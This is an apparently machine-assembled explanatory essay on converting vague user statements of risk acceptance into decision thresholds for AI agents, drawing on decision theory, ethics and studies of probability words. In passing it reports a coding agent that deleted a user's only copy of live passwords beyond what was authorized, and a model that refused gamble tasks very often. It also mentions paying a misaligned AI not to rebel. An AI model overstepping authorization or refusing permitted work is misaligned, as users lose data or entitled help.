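# How an AI assistant should turn a vague statement of risk acceptance into a decision threshold

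## What a user says when they accept a risk

AI assistants now edit code, move files and send messages, as well as answer questions. Some of this work goes wrong, and users often say in advance what risk they are willing to accept. They make *risk-acceptance statements* such as "some risk is fine" or "I'm OK with it if it's unlikely to break". To act on such a statement, an assistant needs a *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which it does not act without asking, but users seldom give one.

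This gap mattered less when assistants only gave advice. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that a chatbot affects the world mostly through a person, who reads its suggestions and decides what to do. An agent, meaning a system that takes complex actions with little supervision, acts without that check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also describes how one high-level task can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services. A vague remark at the start may therefore govern steps the user never sees.

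### Estimate, evaluation and acceptance

Suppose a user says of a change to a program, "It probably won't break, it would be annoying if it did, and I'm fine with that." The first clause estimates how likely failure is, the second evaluates how bad it would be, and only the third expresses acceptance, a willingness to go ahead anyway. In ordinary speech, people mix the three. Someone who calls the change "a small risk" may mean that failure is unlikely, that it would do little damage, or that they don't much care.

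The Society for Risk Analysis glossary (2018) defines risk acceptance as an attitude, in which the risk is "judged acceptable by a particular individual or group". An attitude can't be shown to be wrong in the same way as a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him, while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists end up identical. But if the cart doesn't match the detective's list, the list is wrong, whereas if it doesn't match the husband's, he has made a mistake in the shopping.

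When a user says "It probably won't break," they are making an estimate, which has to fit the facts about the program. If they add "I'm fine with that," they are also giving the assistant permission to take the risk, and if the assistant does more than they allowed, the mistake is the assistant's. If the change does break the program, the breakage counts against the estimate but not against the acceptance, because the user had already said they were fine with this happening.

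A user may say "fine" only to end the conversation, without actually accepting the risk. A user who does accept it may later take that back. More tests of the program improve the estimate of the risk, but they can't show whether the user accepts it. The assistant can learn that only from the user or from evidence about the user.

A user's wording often doesn't show whether they are making a forecast or giving permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat, with the same content each time. "It'll be fine", typed just before a risky change, is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a forecast, which the assistant should correct if the tests look bad, or a go-ahead.

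Philosophers also use "acceptance" to mean taking a proposition as a premise when deliberating and acting, as Soter describes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*. An assistant should distinguish this from accepting a risk. A user who says "assume it won't break" is accepting a proposition and asking for a plan that leaves failure out, while a user who says "I'm fine if it breaks" agrees to bear a failure that the plan still treats as possible.

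### Why the estimate and the evaluation do not settle the acceptance

An assistant can't always work out the right choice for a user from how likely failure is and how bad it would be. It may also need to know the user's *risk attitude*, which is how a person trades possible losses against possible gains, given the probabilities and the value of each outcome. Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example in which Nate and Kate are choosing between a popular restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value dinner at the popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one, and both put the chance of getting a table at the popular one at about 50%. Nate tries the popular restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree on the probabilities and the values, but they choose differently because their risk attitudes differ.

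*Precis of Risk and Rationality*, by the philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), compares a dull, stable job worth 4 units of value with a start-up that has a 20% chance of failing (worth 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (worth 4), a 29% chance of great success (worth 6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (worth 7). The start-up's probability-weighted average is 4.01, slightly more than the job's value. A person who gives extra weight to the worse outcomes might value the start-up at 3.10, and one who gives extra weight to the better outcomes might value it at 4.88. On Buchak's theory both are rational, and the first should take the job while the second should choose the start-up.

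Not everyone agrees that risk attitudes are separate from beliefs and desires. *Risk and motivation* (2019) treats them as intentions, policies a person adopts for weighing good possibilities against bad ones, and holds that beliefs and values don't settle which policy to adopt. *What is risk aversion?* objects to views that separate risk attitudes from desires entirely, and proposes that people have desires about chances as well as about concrete outcomes. On this account, Kate may simply dislike having her dinner depend on a coin flip. The dispute changes little for an assistant, because on either view it could know that the user has a 5% chance of failing and losing 20 hours, and still not know whether this user would go ahead.

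In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated attitudes to risk from estimates of danger. They had six models and 100 people steer a drone, triage patients and invest money. In each task, participants first rated how dangerous the situation looked and then chose an action, so the researchers could compare the actions of participants who reported the same danger. Five of the six models kept almost the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

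A sentence such as "I'm fine if it's unlikely" makes the user's acceptance depend on a *probability word*, a word or phrase for how likely something is. The assistant has to estimate the chance of failure and then decide whether this user would call that chance "unlikely". People attach very different numbers to such words, so a user who would accept a 20% chance and one who would accept only 5% can type the same sentence. If the assistant then acts against the user's wishes, it may have estimated the chance badly or misread the word, and these errors need different fixes.

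### The running example, and what it leaves open

Suppose a user asks an assistant to upgrade a software library, a package of ready-made code that the user's program depends on. The upgrade saves 2 hours of work if it succeeds and takes 20 hours to repair if it fails. These figures are the *stakes*, which are what the user gains if the action succeeds and loses if it fails. The user says "some risk is fine".

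That sentence does not name the harm. The user probably pictures the repair, but an upgrade might also delete data or break a colleague's program. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of this kind of misunderstanding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, received a casually worded request to clean up a folder of five files. It deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The paper classes this as a failure to infer what the user had authorized, since the assistant was able to do the job properly.

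The user also hasn't said how probable or how severe a harm they would accept, and the assistant can't infer one limit from the other. A 5% chance of losing 20 hours and a 50% chance of losing 2 hours both have an expected loss of one hour, yet many people would accept one and refuse the other.

Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an agent's action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A user can get a broken program working again after twenty unpleasant hours of repair, but can't recover lost data that had no backup.

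The user who accepts a risk may not be the only one who bears the loss. If a whole team uses the program, a user who says "fine" shifts part of the 20 hours onto colleagues who said nothing. The Society for Risk Analysis calls this risk transfer. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that anyone deciding whether a risk is acceptable should consider the views of everyone who may be exposed to it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the same problem for bystanders who never dealt with the agent, along with the question of whose consent governs what happens to them.

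Finally, the user may be accepting the risk for this upgrade only or for every later one too. If each upgrade independently has an 8% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten fails is about 57%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an earlier system, Janus, which turned a user's single decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Some designers therefore interpret broad permissions narrowly. Under the protocol in *MobileGrail* (2026), a safety system for agents that operate phones, "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorize a transfer to Ella's account. However, the designers chose that rule, and it isn't evidence of what users mean by such sentences.

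### Five readings of "some risk is fine"

A *reading* is an interpretation of a vague statement that is precise enough to decide a case. A statement about "risk" can have several readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people ordinarily use the word rather vaguely for situations where something bad may or may not happen. Its technical senses include the unwanted event itself, the probability of that event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of severity. These technical definitions have had almost no influence on ordinary speech, so an assistant cannot look up the correct one and apply it.

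If the user means probability by "risk", they have set a cap on how likely failure can be, however much damage it would do. If they mean damage, they have capped its severity and will accept any failure, however likely, as long as the repair is small enough. If they mean probability multiplied by severity, they have capped the expected loss, which is the average loss over many such upgrades. The Society for Risk Analysis warns that the suitability of any such measure depends on the situation, and this includes expected loss, even though it looks the most scientific.

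The user may also want only to rule out the worst case, such as permanent data loss, without setting any limit on ordinary trouble. Even this requires deciding whether very unlikely outcomes count. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish people who care most about avoiding the worst outcome from people who ignore very improbable outcomes, and the two groups would disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of losing the data matters.

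A user who says "some risk is fine, use your judgement" may instead be handing over the decision, which raises the question of whose risk attitude the assistant should apply. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude, and an off-the-shelf tool, which works within limits set by its developer. An assistant that does neither falls back on the attitude it acquired in training, which varies between models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models choices between a sure payoff and a gamble at even odds. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed close to the average payoff, and the setting had little effect on its choices. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 refused very often. The gambles were artificial, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict what agents do in real work.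 Still, given the same discretion, one assistant would plausibly upgrade the library and another would leave it alone.

The table applies the five readings to the running example and three variants of it. The caps are arbitrary and only for illustration.

| Reading | 8% chance of 20 hours' repair | 30% chance of 20 hours' repair | 1% chance of 60 hours' repair | 0.1% chance of permanent data loss, valued at 500 hours |
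|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 10% | Go ahead | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Severity at most 40 hours | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask | Ask |
| Expected loss at most 1 hour | Ask (1.6 hours) | Ask (6 hours) | Go ahead (0.6 hours) | Go ahead (0.5 hours) |
| No permanent loss | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |
| Discretion | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant |

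No two of the four caps and bans agree on every case. For the 20-hour failure, the first gives a decision threshold of 10% and the third gives one of 5%. The severity cap and the ban on permanent loss give no threshold for this failure, because under them the assistant never needs to ask. All four ignore the 2 hours that the upgrade would save. Fischhoff argues against judging risks apart from the benefits that come with them, and a user who weighed 2 hours gained against 20 lost would break even at a failure probability of about 9%.

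An assistant or its designer can make a *silent numeric reading* by picking one of these numbers and acting on it without showing it to the user. The assistant can instead ask a *clarifying question* before acting to find out which reading the user intends, such as "Would you still want the upgrade if there were a one-in-twelve chance of losing 20 hours to it?" Whether to ask depends on the *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer is expected to improve the decision, before subtracting the downside of asking. That value is zero if every reading the user might plausibly hold leads to the same action.

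*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) provides some evidence that spelling things out helps. Automatic checkers separated permitted from forbidden actions better when the request stated its scope. The paper recommends asking when the scope is uncertain, but it did not measure how often an assistant would have to ask. A *read-back* leaves less work to the user. The assistant restates its interpretation before acting, so the user can correct it: "I'll go ahead unless I think the chance of a 20-hour repair is above 10%."

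## How a tolerance for risk fixes a decision threshold

### The break-even probability

For a user who cares only about the average result, the stakes fix the decision threshold. Let B be what the user gains if the upgrade succeeds, L what they lose if it fails, and p the probability of failure. Leaving the library alone counts as zero. The average result of upgrading is (1 − p)B − pL, which is above zero when p is below B/(B + L), so upgrading is the better choice below that threshold. With 2 hours to gain and 20 to lose, the threshold is a 2/22, or about 9%, chance of failure.

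Now suppose that failure would lose the user 2,000 hours, because it would corrupt a database that someone built by hand. The threshold drops to 2/2,002, or about 0.1%. The first threshold is about ninety times as high, though the user may type "some risk is fine" in both cases. An assistant that always took the phrase to mean 5% would turn down some worthwhile upgrades in the first case and, in the second, accept a gamble that saves two hours if it succeeds but loses 98 on average.

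The same expression gives the average time a user loses to a misplaced threshold. With 20 hours at stake, an upgrade with an 8% chance of failing saves the user about a quarter of an hour on average, so it hardly matters whether the assistant stops at 7% or 9%. Each extra percentage point of failure probability loses the user another 20 hours on average when 2,000 hours are at stake. An assistant therefore has more to gain from finding out how bad a failure would be than from refining a threshold for small repairs.

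The rule comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer worked it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues set out the derivation in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). B is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Treating a sick patient corresponds to a successful upgrade, so this formula gives the lowest acceptable probability of success, while B/(B + L) gives the highest acceptable probability of failure. If B is 2 and H is 20, the doctor needs to be 91% sure that the patient has the disease, which leaves a 9% chance of error.

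Pauker and Kassirer also considered a doctor who can order a test before deciding whether to treat. This doctor has two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the higher one, and tests in between. The gap between them depends on how reliable and how dangerous the test is, as well as on the treatment. For the upgrade, the test could be a trial run on a copy of the program or a question to the user. The value of asking the question needs a separate calculation.

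The probability and the severity have to stay separate in these formulas. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that doctors define some diseases by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, and that the harm of the clot can then enter the calculation twice. An assistant could similarly count severity twice if a security tool labels an action "high risk" because the damage would be severe and the assistant then lowers its threshold for the same reason.

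### Answering or abstaining

A model that can either answer a question or decline it faces the same choice. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the model 1 point for a right answer, take away k points for a wrong one and give nothing for abstaining. If the model's confidence is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)k on average. This is at least zero when c is at least k/(1 + k). The model should therefore be 50% sure when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, 91% sure when it costs ten times as much, and 99% sure when it costs a hundred times as much. (The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed how often they answered as the penalty rose.)

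In the upgrade example, k is 10 because the user stands to lose ten times what they might gain. Only this ratio matters, so a user who can't estimate either outcome in hours could still give the assistant the ratio by saying, "A failed upgrade would hurt me about ten times as much as a successful one would help."

### When the average is not enough

A person who chooses by average payoff alone is *risk-neutral*, and many people aren't. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma gives the example of someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Economists usually explain such choices by distinguishing an amount of money from its *utility*, which measures how much that amount matters to the person. If each further pound matters less than the one before, utility rises along a flattening curve. If utility equals the square root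 of the amount, for example, the certain £100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an average utility of about 8.7, so the person takes the £100.

With a curve of this kind, the threshold depends on the user's circumstances. Suppose utility is the square root of the hours a user has free this month. A user with 100 free hours should accept the upgrade up to a failure probability of 8.6%, close to the risk-neutral 9.1%. With only 25 free hours, the threshold drops to 6.6%, because a 20-hour repair would use up most of them.

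Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that curved utility can't account for plausible levels of risk aversion. A curve that bends enough to explain why people refuse small gambles also implies that they would refuse very attractive large ones.

No utility curve fits the usual answers to a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais and described by Clatterbuck and colleagues. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both choices, taking the riskier option means exchanging an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people refuse this exchange when it means giving up a certainty, but accept it when neither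 option is certain. This matters for assistants because the outcome of leaving the library alone is usually close to certain.

Buchak's theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, allows for such choices. It keeps the outcomes' values and adds a risk function, r, that adjusts their probabilities. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r leaves the probabilities unchanged, the result is the ordinary average. In Buchak's example of a cautious person, r squares each probability, so an 80% chance of something better counts as only 64%. This function gives the start-up its low score of 3.10.

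The worst outcome of the upgrade is a loss of 20 hours, and success is 22 hours better. The risk-weighted value is therefore −20 + 22 × r(1 − p), which is positive when r(1 − p) exceeds 20/22, or about 0.909. If r squares the probability of success, that probability must exceed the square root of 0.909, or about 0.953, so the threshold for failure falls from 9% to about 4.7%. An upgrade with an 8% chance of failing, which a risk-neutral user would narrowly accept, now has a value of about −1.4 hours. For the risk-inclined person in Buchak's example, r takes the square root instead, and the threshold rises to about 17%.

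A user might also stop at about 5% because they dislike repairs, even if they aren't cautious about chances. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a multiplier to the medical formula for patients who weigh the harm of treatment more heavily than the harm of the disease, and suggest that this may bring its thresholds closer to the ones people use. Similarly, a user who minds an hour of repair twice as much as they value an hour saved has a threshold of 2/42, or 4.8%. An assistant can't tell this user from the cautious one by a single decision, but it could by comparing decisions with different stakes. If an upgrade could save 20 hours and a failure would take only 2 hours to repair, the user who dislikes repairs would accept up to an 83% chance of failure, and the cautious one only up to 70%.

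Real upgrades can fail in more than one way, and then the assistant has no single probability to compare with a threshold. Suppose an upgrade has a 4% chance of causing a 20-hour repair and a 0.1% chance of losing data worth 500 hours. The average gain is 0.6 hours. Under the squared function, the calculation starts at −500, adds 0.998 × 480 for avoiding the data loss and 0.920 × 22 for also avoiding the repair, and comes to about −0.7. The cautious user should decline, even though they would accept either risk alone.

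### Caps and bans

A cap on the probability of failure (a *chance constraint*) and an absolute ban on one outcome both ignore how gains compare with losses. The table gives the highest probability of failure at which an assistant would go ahead under each kind of rule.

| Rule | 2 hours to gain, 20 to lose | 2 hours to gain, 2,000 to lose | 20 hours to gain, 20 to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 9.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
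| Risk-weighted, cautious (square) | 4.7% | 0.05% | 29% |
| Risk-weighted, bold (square root) | 17% | 0.2% | 75% |
| Chance constraint of 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ban on losing 2,000 hours | No limit | 0% | No limit |

In the first two columns, moving from the cautious risk function to the bold one raises the threshold about fourfold, while the change in the size of the loss lowers it about ninetyfold. More extreme risk functions would have larger effects, but for attitudes in this range, misjudging the stakes causes a larger error in the threshold than misjudging the user's attitude to risk.

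A chance constraint is easy to state, and it suits a user who can't put a value on the loss. But a 5% limit, for example, would let an assistant take a 4% chance of losing 2,000 hours to save two hours, and would stop it from taking a 6% chance of losing 20 hours to save 200.

As the loss L grows without limit, the threshold B/(B + L) shrinks to zero, which amounts to an absolute ban. Taken literally, a ban on data loss would stop nearly all work, because almost any change to a computer has some tiny chance of destroying data. A designer can make the ban workable by turning it into a chance constraint with a very low cap, such as one in a million, or by applying it to a kind of action, such as deleting a file that has no backup. An assistant can check whether a backup exists more easily than it can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk.

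### One action or fifty

A 1% limit on the risk of each action is much looser than a 1% limit on the risk of the whole project, because an assistant may take dozens of actions after a user says once that "some risk is fine". If each of 50 actions has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 39%. To keep the risk for the whole project at 1%, the assistant would have to limit the risk of each action to about 0.02%.

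Which of them the user needs depends on whether successes can make up for a failure. Suppose each of the 50 actions saves 2 hours if it succeeds and requires a 20-hour repair if it fails. The user gains 89 hours on average, so the 39% chance of at least one repair is no reason to stop. But if any failure would destroy the only copy of the project's data, later successes won't bring it back, and the user needs the limit for the whole project.

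The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If all 50 actions rest on the same belief about how the program works, they may succeed or fail together. The chance of any failure then stays at 1%, but a failure would require 50 repairs and 1,000 hours of work.

Repeating a gamble makes at least one failure more likely, but it can also make caution less reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would decline a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails, but would be more willing to take a hundred such tosses. Thoma describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. In a single emergency, choosing the certain rescue seems neither irrational nor immoral. Over a hundred independent emergencies, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer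 than the 100 people whom the certain option would save is below 0.5%.

Risks even out much more slowly for actions close to the threshold. If a user accepts a hundred upgrades, each with an 8% chance of failing, they gain 24 hours on average but have about a 28% chance of a net loss. An assistant shouldn't assume that the risks will even out for one user over a few months of work.

Limits on the assistant itself can distort its choices over a long series of actions. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* models agents whose run ends when they exhaust a budget or fail too often. Even an agent that simply maximizes its results may take more or less risk than the person it works for would like, because that person doesn't face the same cut-off.

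### Whose attitude to risk should govern

Suppose the upgrade has a 6% chance of failing. An assistant that goes by the average would proceed, but one that uses the squared risk function would not. Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), distinguishes three views about which risk attitude someone should apply when choosing for another person. On the first, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. On the second, the chooser must apply one particular attitude, such as neutrality or caution, whoever the other person is. On the third, the chooser must defer to the other person's attitude.

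People's behaviour doesn't settle how much risk to take on someone else's behalf. Thoma cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that what people choose for others has little relation to what they predict those others would choose. Whether people take more or less risk for others than for themselves depends on the setting.

#### Copying the user

One argument for deferring to a person's risk attitude is that it helps determine which gambles are in their interest. Another is that overriding it fails to respect their autonomy. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* explains Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes.

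Thoma thinks the strength of these arguments depends on what risk attitudes are. For example, one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by 2 years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The patient would have chosen the first, but someone else picks the second for her and she loses no years. She has still lost something she wanted if she also valued not being in danger, but not if her caution was only a way to keep as many years as possible.

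If caution is only a method, it isn't obvious why anyone else has to adopt it. Thoma compares it to a shopper's habit of always taking the left one of two identical lettuces. A friend doing the shopping for them could ignore that habit without disrespect. Risk attitudes may matter more than this, since they can be part of a person's character, but a cautious person might still be happy to have someone bolder act for them.

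An assistant can often avoid this dispute because its user has given it an instruction. Thoma notes that proxies who receive concrete instructions seem to take on an obligation to follow them. A user who says "stop if the chance of a long repair is above 5%" has given such an instruction, and the assistant must follow it whether the user's caution is a method or a value. "Some risk is fine" is also an instruction, though a much less definite one.

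#### Defaulting to caution

Clatterbuck and colleagues report Buchak's view that when a person's attitude to risk is unknown, one should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If their attitude is known, one should use it. Buchak's example is a driver who finds that the back seatbelts in a carpool are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without them, but doesn't need permission to fix them and arrive late, even if all the passengers would rather have taken the risk. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that choosing a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people. In an earlier version of this idea, the choice distributes them among the person's possible future selves, and the worst-off of these have a special claim. Thoma replies that this would also seem to justify caution when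 the person's attitude is known, though Buchak defers to the person's attitude in that case.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that over-caution does harm too. A financial planner who is more timid than the client deprives the client of a chance at higher returns, and the client can reasonably complain. Assuming that losses matter more than missed gains is already risk-averse. In the upgrade example, a risk-neutral user whose assistant refuses a 6% chance of failure loses about 0.7 hours on average, which is trivial once but adds up to 68 hours over a hundred such refusals.

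Philosophers also disagree about people who have only bad options. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a risky option for such a person even if it is worse on average. As Thoma describes the argument, the chance of lifting the person to a minimally decent life justifies the gamble. Thoma also cites Jonker, who concludes instead that we have especially strong reasons to be cautious with vulnerable people. Few software upgrades involve only bad options, but a user whose program is already failing the night before a deadline may well want a risky repair they would refuse on an ordinary day.

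Luc Bovens defends a different kind of caution: someone who chooses for others may be more conservative than they would be, because the chooser will feel responsible if things go badly. Thoma answers that if choosers can really decide which attitude to take, it is unclear why they may depart from the other person's attitude only by being more cautious. For an assistant, the responsibility would fall largely on the company that built it, so Bovens's argument supports the company's caution more than the user's.

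#### Going by the average

The argument for risk neutrality is strongest from the designer's point of view. Thoma asks whether an artificial agent stands in for its individual user or for those who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators. A self-driving car might face a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. A designer deciding for 100,000 such cases can expect 300 deaths if the cars stay in their lanes and 200 if they change lanes, and would find it very hard to justify the cautious choice of staying.

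The upgrade has the same structure. If 10,000 users each accept one upgrade with an 8% chance of failing, they are almost certain to save time as a group. But about 800 of them will lose 20 hours each, and the hours that other users save don't compensate them. Many users might also have declined the upgrade. In the lottery experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues summarize, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse. Thoma sees a serious drawback whether the assistant follows each user's attitude to risk or aims for the best total. Following each user's attitude almost certainly makes the total worse, while aiming for the best total imposes choices that many users would reject and may then be held responsible for.

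This conflict largely disappears for small actions that an assistant repeats very often for the same person, because the user receives both the gains and the losses and so has the same reason as the designer to go by the average. The conflict remains for rare actions with large losses, where the case for following the user's own attitude to risk is stronger.

A uniform default can also be too cautious. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that Buchak's approach, when extended to uncertain choices affecting many people, can recommend options that go against everyone's rational preferences.

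These arguments concern risks that an assistant takes for its user, not an AI's attitude towards its own rewards. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, partly so that people could pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. An AI with that preference could still apply its user's attitude to risk when deciding about the upgrade.

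#### Mixed arrangements

Clatterbuck and colleagues list several options for designers between full deference and full control. An assistant can copy its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable, or it can start from a default and adjust partway towards the user. A company can also offer a menu, as investment firms do. In one firm's illustration, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one returned 10% with a maximum loss of 44%. A coding assistant could similarly offer settings that make it stop at different probabilities of a long repair, and show how often each setting had led to one.

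If a user has said that some risk is fine, copying their attitude to risk within limits seems the best supported of these options, at least when the user alone bears the loss. Buchak and the defenders of deference would both have the assistant follow an attitude it knows. But the assistant can learn little about the user's attitude from "some risk is fine". The statement rules out a user who would refuse every risk, but it fits both a cautious user who would stop at 4.7% and a bold one who would stop at 17%.

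## Experiments on the numbers people attach to probability words

For about sixty years, researchers have collected the numbers people attach to probability words such as "unlikely". The average for a given word is fairly consistent across studies, but it is a poor guide to what a particular user means. An assistant that uses the average as its decision threshold may therefore misread a user who says "I'm fine with it if it's unlikely to break."

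### A phrase its own authors disagreed about

In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, while the planners had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had gone over the text together and approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

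A larger survey found closer agreement on some words. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts to put a number on each of 41 expressions, and gave a shorter version to 63 policy officers who read such reports. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one, and sixteen expressions met that standard. Among analysts, 99% put "almost certainly" close to 90%, and 80% put "unlikely" close to 20%, but only 49% agreed on "serious possibility".

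Even this kind of consensus is imprecise for someone who has to make a decision, because answers of 10% and 30% for "unlikely" both count as agreement. In the running example, where the user stands to gain 2 hours or lose 20, the user would lose an average of 12 minutes if the upgrade had a 10% chance of failing and 4.6 hours if it had a 30% chance.

Mauboussin and Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* describes a similar exercise with about two dozen NATO officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports. The officers also agreed on some words and differed widely on others. The Mauboussins got similar results from a larger sample of people outside the intelligence world.

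### One word, many probabilities

*Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), an early academic study, collected the probabilities that 188 people attached to 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, but phrases that look like opposites did not get probabilities that add up to 1. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, rather than 0.21. So a user who accepts an upgrade that is "quite likely to work" seems to allow a 21% chance of failure, while one who accepts an upgrade that is "quite unlikely to break" seems to allow only 11%, though few users would expect the wording to make that much difference.

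A single number per phrase also hides that one person can use the same word for many probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, represent this with a *membership function*, a curve showing how well a word fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The curve isn't a probability distribution, since the area under it need not equal 1. A word may fit several probabilities perfectly.

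To draw one person's curve for a word, researchers show them pairs of spinners, discs whose coloured sectors represent probabilities. The person says which spinner the word describes better, and by how much. It is quicker to have people rate how well the word fits each spinner. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reports that these ratings give a good approximation to the same curve.

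Most of the curves have a single peak and cover a wide range. When Wallsten and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest probability a word could mean, the typical range was about 10 percentage points for "almost impossible" and over 50 for "possible". Only a few terms, such as "toss-up", are close to exact. The curves also predict behaviour to some extent. In one experiment, participants bid for lotteries whose odds a forecaster had described in words, and their bids generally fitted their own curves for those words.

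An assistant that somehow had its user's curve would still have to turn it into a threshold, because, as Wallsten and Budescu put it, "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions". Suppose that, for this user, the fit of "unlikely" rises from 0 at a probability of 0% to a peak at 10%, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 40%. The assistant could set the threshold at the peak, 10%, or at the average of all the probabilities weighted by how well the word fits them, about 17%. It could also use the highest probability that the word fits at least half as well as it fits the peak, which is 25%, or the highest it fits at all, which is just under 40%.

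The peak of the curve, where the word fits best, is probably the wrong threshold, though most studies measure something close to it by asking for the best single number. A user who accepts failure "if it's unlikely" accepts any probability they would still call unlikely. Taken literally, the statement sets the threshold near the upper end of the curve, where the word fits badly and the user is least sure that it applies.

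### Agreement on average and spread between people

The mathematician Adam Kucharski recently ran an online quiz in which over 5,000 people compared pairs of probability phrases and then gave each phrase a percentage. He released more than 150,000 of their judgements in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Thimons (2026) analysed the percentages that 5,174 people gave for 19 phrases in *Tidy Tuesday*. The table shows some of the results. Its last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers.

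| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Little chance | 10% | 5–20% |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |

The medians are orderly and stable from one group to another. Wark's analysts most often put "unlikely" at 20%, which is also the median in the quiz. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which reports an Australian-led experiment, found an average of 22% when the word stood alone. If an assistant had to guess one number for "unlikely" for a whole population of users, 20% would be defensible.

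The median is much less useful for a single user. About a tenth of the quiz's participants put "unlikely" at 5% or lower, and about a tenth put it at 30% or higher. In the running example, an upgrade with a 5% chance of failing gains the user 0.9 hours on average, while one with a 30% chance loses 4.6. An assistant that applied the median to everyone would stop too late for users who mean 5% or lower and too early for those who mean 30% or higher.

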